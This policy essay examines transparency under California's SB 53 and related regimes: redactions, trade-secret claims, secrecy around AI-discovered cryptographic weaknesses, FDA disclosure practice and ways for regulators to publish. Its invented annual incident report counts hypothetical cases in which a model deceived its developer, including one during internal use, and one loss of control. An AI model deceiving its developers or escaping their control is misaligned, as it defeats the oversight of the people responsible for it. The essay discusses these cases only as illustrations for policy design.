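SB 53 lets a developer remove text from a document it must publish when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without giving the secret away, and keep the removed text for five years (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws).

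Suppose Corbel's published report reads: "The model broke into [removed] of ten mock hospital networks. Test result, removed as a trade secret." Readers would know a number is missing and could ask how a score can be a trade secret, but Corbel would not have to answer. The "necessary" standard is fairly demanding, but since no state official routinely receives the full text, Corbel's decision would stand unless the Attorney General investigated.

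Five years is also a short time to keep records relevant to long-term effects. If a chatbot's effect on children showed up in school results seven years after its release, the developer could already have lawfully deleted the passages about the effects it expected.

Documents that go only to the state have stronger protection. Anyone can normally request a California agency's records under the California Public Records Act, and the agency must release whatever parts are not exempt. SB 53 fully exempts critical safety incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use, and employees' reports. The legislature said it exempted them because publishing them could endanger people or make an incident harder to deal with.

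Some incident reports would be dangerous to publish. But the exemption covers a whole report even if only one paragraph is dangerous, and it has no end date. A historian in 2050 will have no more right to read the incident reports of 2026 than a journalist has today. The rule makes much more sense for employees' reports, where a few details about a meeting could reveal who wrote them. The exemption means that nobody can make Cal OES publish a warning about an incident, but it doesn't expressly forbid the agency to publish one.

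Article 78 of the EU's AI Act also requires the European Commission and national authorities to keep what companies give them confidential, with specific mention of trade secrets, source code and national security. However, a separate regulation from 2001 lets anyone living in the EU ask the Commission for a document. The Commission can refuse in order to protect a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Applicants seldom win on that ground, but a European journalist can at least appeal against a refusal and argue about the public interest, whereas a Californian journalist who wants an incident report depends on the agency choosing to release it.

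### How trade-secret claims could defeat these laws

Two weeks before California's governor signed SB 53, *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) argued on the legal website Lawfare that redactions could defeat this kind of law. The definition of a trade secret is broad. Information generally qualifies if a company keeps it secret and it is valuable because it is secret. That can include training data, research ideas, knowledge of what doesn't work, and even the fact that a company is pursuing a certain ability. Companies in other industries have claimed trade secrecy for cigarette ingredients, fracking chemicals and staff diversity figures.

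Even an honest trade-secret claim can therefore leave the public with a document too redacted to be useful. Hattingh imagines a developer with a new, efficient safety test that competitors could rebuild if they knew the basic idea. The developer could legally redact the whole procedure, leaving readers unable to judge whether the test was any good. Doubtful claims also survive, because trade-secret status often becomes clear only when someone argues about it in court.

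Hattingh also warns that weak laws now could make strong ones harder to pass later. The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court treats trade secrets as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Environmental Protection Agency wanted to publish data about Monsanto's pesticides. The court protected data that Monsanto had submitted while the law promised secrecy, because the company had reasonably relied on the promise, but not data submitted after the promise had ended. A federal appeals court went further in 2002 and struck down a state law that could have made tobacco companies' ingredients public. The companies had no explicit promise, but the court thought they could expect secrecy because American law had traditionally allowed it.

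Hattingh proposes two changes. First, a company could not withhold a trade secret if the public needed to know it to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risk. Second, each company would send its redactions to the Attorney General, who could challenge them after hearing the company's side. Both ideas resemble existing law. California denies trade-secret protection to certain health and safety data, and federal rules on hazardous chemicals let members of the public petition for a challenge.

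SB 53 as signed contains neither change. When Hattingh wrote, no company had yet published anything under it, so the fear that companies would redact too much was a prediction. The constitutional argument is more pressing because, since January 2026, developers have been writing documents under a law that explicitly allows them to keep their trade secrets. If courts follow the Monsanto case, a stricter law could still cover future documents, but each year of delay gives companies more existing documents to protect and a longer tradition to cite.

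Reviewing every redaction would take a lot of lawyers. To reduce the cost, the state could require developers to file the full text automatically and have officials check one redaction in five, chosen at random. A company that could not justify a redaction would have to publish the passage and pay a penalty. Companies would have to think about every redaction because they couldn't know which ones officials would check.

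### The cryptography warning of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography, the mathematics that keeps payments, passwords and messages unreadable to outsiders. Their researchers had been testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. SB 53 would not have required a report, because discovering a weakness is not a critical safety incident.

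The public did learn that the weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, pose no immediate threat to the public, and don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

Anthropic had been much more open about earlier findings. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks in detail. In late November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new standards. *Feds: AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the company shared those results with the government and a group of outside cryptographers before publishing them.

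| 2026 | What was weak | Effect on systems in use | What the public received |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | HAWK, a new signature scheme, and a cut-down version of the AES cipher | None | Full description |
| November | Lattice cryptography | None in practice | Papers, after outside experts had seen the results |
| December | Unnamed methods now in use | Some, not an immediate threat | A warning |

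Publishing less makes sense as publishing becomes more dangerous, but the December warning caused its own problems. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes a week of speculation about the missing details, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being exposed. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

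#### Guessing at the secret

Experts guessed too, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects what several of them said. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affected both RSA and elliptic curves, the two main methods that secure web connections. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which algorithms the National Security Agency (NSA) had told operators to remove and inferred that the secret might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve was "broken".

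Valsorda's method shows how hard it is to warn people while keeping the secret. Useful advice reveals part of it, because anyone can compare what officials want replaced with what they leave alone. If the inference is right, the silence kept ordinary people confused but didn't keep the secret from experts or foreign intelligence agencies for long.

Schneier also points out that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. The best known attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 steps. If someone found an attack that took 2^100 steps, cryptographers would call the curve broken. But 2^100 is about 1.3 × 10^30, so a computer doing 10^18 steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. Officials could have published a rough estimate like this for the real attack without naming the algorithm. People would have had some idea whether to worry this week or in ten years.

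Some people need to know more than that. Matishak and Martin report the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can. Keeping the method secret doesn't protect messages that a spy has already copied. A clinic that sends records which must stay private for 30 years would want to know today whether its system is affected, though someone paying for groceries needn't care.

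#### The agency that decides

The NSA helps protect American systems, but it also breaks other countries' codes, and a weakness that stays secret could help it do that. Soghoian asks whether the agency knew about these weaknesses before the companies did. Nobody without access to classified information can answer that, and there is no public evidence that it did.

Confirmation from another country's government helps a little. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the discovery was new and valid. But his agency had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels, and he referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA.

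The NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research at AI companies and let the agency see significant findings first, according to a Reuters story in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused such research at the agency's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the government is right to decide "who sees what when". Soghoian told Reuters that the effort will fail because foreign companies will do the research anyway.

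These views conflict less than they seem to. A government is better placed than a company to decide whether to publish how to attack its own hospitals and banks. But it can't keep that secret forever. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that someone else will soon do the same.

#### When this kind of secrecy should end

It is acceptable for officials to keep a danger partly secret if delaying disclosure reduces the harm and the people at risk get some protection in the meantime. The December case meets this standard only in part.

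| Condition | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publishing would do a specific harm | Probably met, since attackers could use the methods before defenders replace vulnerable systems |
| Those who can fix the problem know about it | Partly; Cloudflare had a briefing, but many smaller software makers probably did not |
| People at risk know what to do | Partly; they know to change systems but not how urgently |
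| An independent expert has seen the evidence and can speak freely | Apparently not |
| Officials have said when the secrecy will end | No |

The lack of independent experts who can speak publicly is the easiest failure to repair. As Soghoian understands it, the people who know the details have had to promise silence, so he recommends briefing outside cryptographers and letting them talk. They could tell the public whether the official description was fair, without describing the attack. He would also have NIST, which sets civilian standards, speak for the government on the subject instead of the NSA.

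An end date is harder to choose. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to change over by the end of 2030, and a US executive order gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish. Waiting for the last of them would take far too long. It would be better for officials to name the algorithm within a few months, once major software makers have replacements ready, and publish the method of attack when the most important systems have changed. If someone else published or used the attack first, the secrecy should end immediately. An agency could have more time if it gave a public reason and set a new date.

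### What medicine shows about evidence in a regulator's files

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, the 2008 paper mentioned earlier, is the best-known study of what a regulator's files can reveal. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had once reviewed drugs for the FDA, and his colleagues examined 74 trials of 12 drugs, with 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged about half the trials positive, but nearly all looked successful in journals.

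| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in line with it | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A list of every trial companies had started would have been enough to expose the 22 missing ones. The 11 in the next column were harder to catch, because a doctor could read the article and see nothing wrong. Turner and colleagues caught them because the FDA's files recorded what each trial had set out to measure and the result on that measure.

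The drugs looked about a third more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data, with an average benefit of 0.41 rather than 0.31 on a standard scale. With a benefit of 0.31, a random patient on the drug would do better than a random patient on a placebo about 59% of the time, and 0.41 would make that 61%. Even with the missing evidence included, all 12 drugs beat the placebo when Turner and colleagues combined the trials. But a small exaggeration matters when a doctor is weighing a modest benefit against side effects.

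How the researchers got the files is relevant to anyone designing an AI law. They read the FDA's reviews of the four newest drugs on its website, and for the eight older ones they used copies that colleagues had obtained under the federal Freedom of Information Act. SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from California's equivalent law, so researchers would have no way to get those filings and compare them with what AI companies say in public.

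#### What the FDA publishes

When the FDA approves a drug, it posts the reviews by its own doctors and statisticians, with confidential commercial information removed. The AI Now Institute notes that the agency's analysis sometimes differs from the company's conclusions and even challenges them. These reviews are much better than a company's summary because the reviewers have seen the underlying evidence and aren't selling the product. An AI regulator could publish similar reviews after each major release, stating for every important safety claim what the developer concluded, what evidence officials saw, and whether officials agreed. A review of Corbel 4 could be ten pages long and omit every dangerous detail.

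The FDA also runs a public database of adverse events, which are health problems that people had while taking a drug. Doctors, patients and companies all send in reports. A report doesn't show that the drug caused the problem, and the totals can be misleading because they don't account for how many people take each drug. If one drug has 200 reports from 100,000 users and another has 300 from 10 million, the first has 1 report per 500 users and the second has about 1 per 33,000. A similar database for AI would have to include the number of users, which companies don't publish.

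In *The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted* (2021), Christopher Morten and Amy Kapczynski argue that the FDA has the legal power to disclose much of the safety and effectiveness data it treats as confidential, and should do so without waiting for requests. Where disclosure could harm patients' privacy or a company's commercial interests, researchers could sign agreements that restrict how they use the data. The European Medicines Agency has partly done this. It started publishing companies' clinical reports in 2016, though with a long interruption, and companies still seek approval in Europe.

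Restrictions on use would probably protect drug companies better than AI companies. A competitor that wanted to exploit another firm's trial data would usually have to submit it to a regulator, who would notice. An engineer who read about a training method could use it the next day without telling anyone. So the argument applies least to how a company builds its models and best to AI test results, incident records and usage figures, which are also more useful to the public.

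Another difficulty, according to the AI Now Institute, is that start-ups may fear giving larger rivals information about unfinished products. The institute suggests studying how to balance publishing companies' own documents against publishing enough for outsiders to validate the results.

### Five ways to publish

A regulator that decides to publish something has several ways to do it.

| Method | What the public gets | What it protects | Main weakness |
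|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | The main finding in plain words | Dangerous and private details | The writer chooses what to leave out |
| Delayed release | The document itself, months or years later | Plans and unrepaired flaws | Too late for decisions people make now |
| Totals | Counts and rates | Identities, if the groups are large | One very serious case looks like any other |
| Public register | An entry for each model, incident or decision | Anything outside its fixed fields | The fields may leave out what readers need |
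| Access for vetted researchers | The researchers' conclusions | Raw records | Few people can check the work |

Delayed publication is probably the most underused way to protect secrets. Most secrets about AI lose their value quickly. Knowing that the public will read a filing in three years also gives officials a reason to respond to it sensibly and companies a reason not to distort the truth.

No regulator should put chat records online, but vetted researchers could be given access to them. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms to study risks to society. A researcher with similar access to chatbot records could study whether heavy users were becoming more isolated, and publish the results without including any private messages. An independent body should choose the researchers, because a regulator could use the vetting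 to keep out its critics. The company and the regulator should be able to remove private or dangerous details from what the researchers publish, but nothing else.

Aviation combines these methods. NASA collects confidential reports of near misses from pilots and other aviation staff, removes the names, and puts the accounts in a public database. Pilots can learn from these accounts how to avoid someone else's mistake, which they could not learn from a number. In AI, removing names may not hide much, because there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with many thousands of pilots.

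For an incident such as the waterworks near miss, combining methods would work better than using any one alone. The regulator could publish a short warning within days, then its own account of the incident once the developer had fixed the problem. The original report could become public after five years, except for any passage the regulator gave a specific reason to withhold.

### An invented report of six incidents

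Beginning on 1 January 2027, the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Attorney General must produce a similar annual report on employees' disclosures. The state's web page for the Cal OES report, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the first due date but no filed report yet.

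The report might look like this:

| Invented annual report | Number |
|---|---|
| Developers that reported an incident | 5 |
| Critical safety incidents | 6 |
| – model deceived its developer | 4 |
| – loss of control | 1 |
| – theft of or tampering with weights | 1 |
| – catastrophe | 0 |
| Incidents involving internal use | 3 |
| Reports that arrived after the 15-day deadline | 1 |

A careful reader could infer several facts that this leaves out. Five developers had six incidents, so one developer had two and the others had one each. At least two incidents must have killed or injured somebody, because the law counts a loss of control or a theft of weights only if that happens. Four of the six incidents involved deception and three involved internal use, so at least one involved both, which means a model deceived its own developer while working inside the company. One developer also apparently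 broke the law by reporting late.

The reader couldn't find out which developer that was, or whether it made the chatbot on her phone. She couldn't tell whether the developer with two incidents was careless or just better at noticing them. She also couldn't learn from the report whether anyone fixed the problems, which is probably what she would most want to know.

She should also be careful with next year's figure. A rise from 6 incidents to 12 might not mean that AI had become riskier, though newspapers would report that incidents had doubled. If the risk had not changed, chance alone would put at least 12 of the 18 incidents in the second year about 12% of the time. Use of AI might also have doubled, in which case the number of incidents per use would be the same.

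The report may not even keep developers anonymous. If the law covered only five developers, everyone would know that all of them had had an incident. If it covered 20, the report would reveal much less about each. Readers could also identify a developer by matching the table to a newspaper story about a person who was hurt when the developer lost control of its model. The state would then be hiding a name that everybody already knew and withholding a technical lesson that other developers could use.

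Cal OES could greatly improve such a report while keeping it anonymous and aggregated. It could add the number of developers the law covers, how long they typically took to discover an incident, how many had shown that a repair worked, and a paragraph on the causes the incidents had in common.

The real report may well be shorter than the invented one, and it might contain no incidents at all, since the state put even the Hugging Face hack below the threshold. Readers would learn almost nothing from a count of zero about how safe the models were, because it would mainly reflect the definition of an incident. Cal OES should print that definition beside the number.

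### When the government is the secretive one

In July 2026, *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) reported that technology companies and policy groups were worried about a lack of transparency from the US government, which had begun to influence how developers release frontier models. Civilian and intelligence agencies also seemed poorly coordinated. Under these conditions, companies can't easily tell what a model must do to pass an assessment, and the public can't tell whether officials delayed a model because it was dangerous or for some other reason.

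The cryptography rules have the same problem. Reuters could not establish whether the NSA's proposals would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or which agency would enforce them. Yet three of the largest AI companies had already stopped some of their research. Companies could challenge a published rule in court and legislators could amend it, but they can't do either with a private request, even a sensible one.

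The AI Now Institute warns that an agency's leaders may use secrecy to stop people second-guessing their decisions, and suggests legal rules on how information passes between the regulator, researchers and the public. One such rule could require a regulator to publish every decision to delay, restrict or clear a model, with its legal basis and at least a short reason. If part of the reason had to stay secret, the regulator would state the ground for secrecy and set a date to review it.

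Canada's register of government AI systems shows that publishing a list is not enough. The federal government released its first such register in November 2025, covering 409 systems at 42 departments and agencies. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed every entry and found that 86% of the systems, or about 350, were for internal use. Each entry has fields for details such as the system's purpose, developer, data sources and results, which is more than most governments disclose.

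But Das and colleagues found that the register tends to obscure how much discretion staff have when they use a system, what training they need, and how they deal with uncertain results. They call the outcome "visibility without contestability". They studied the register's entries, not how officials use the systems, so some departments may handle these matters well without writing them down.

Someone who is refused a benefit could look up the software in such a register and learn who built it. She would still not know whether an official had looked at her case, whether that official was free to disagree with the software, or where to appeal. Three more fields in the register could provide this information without revealing any secrets.
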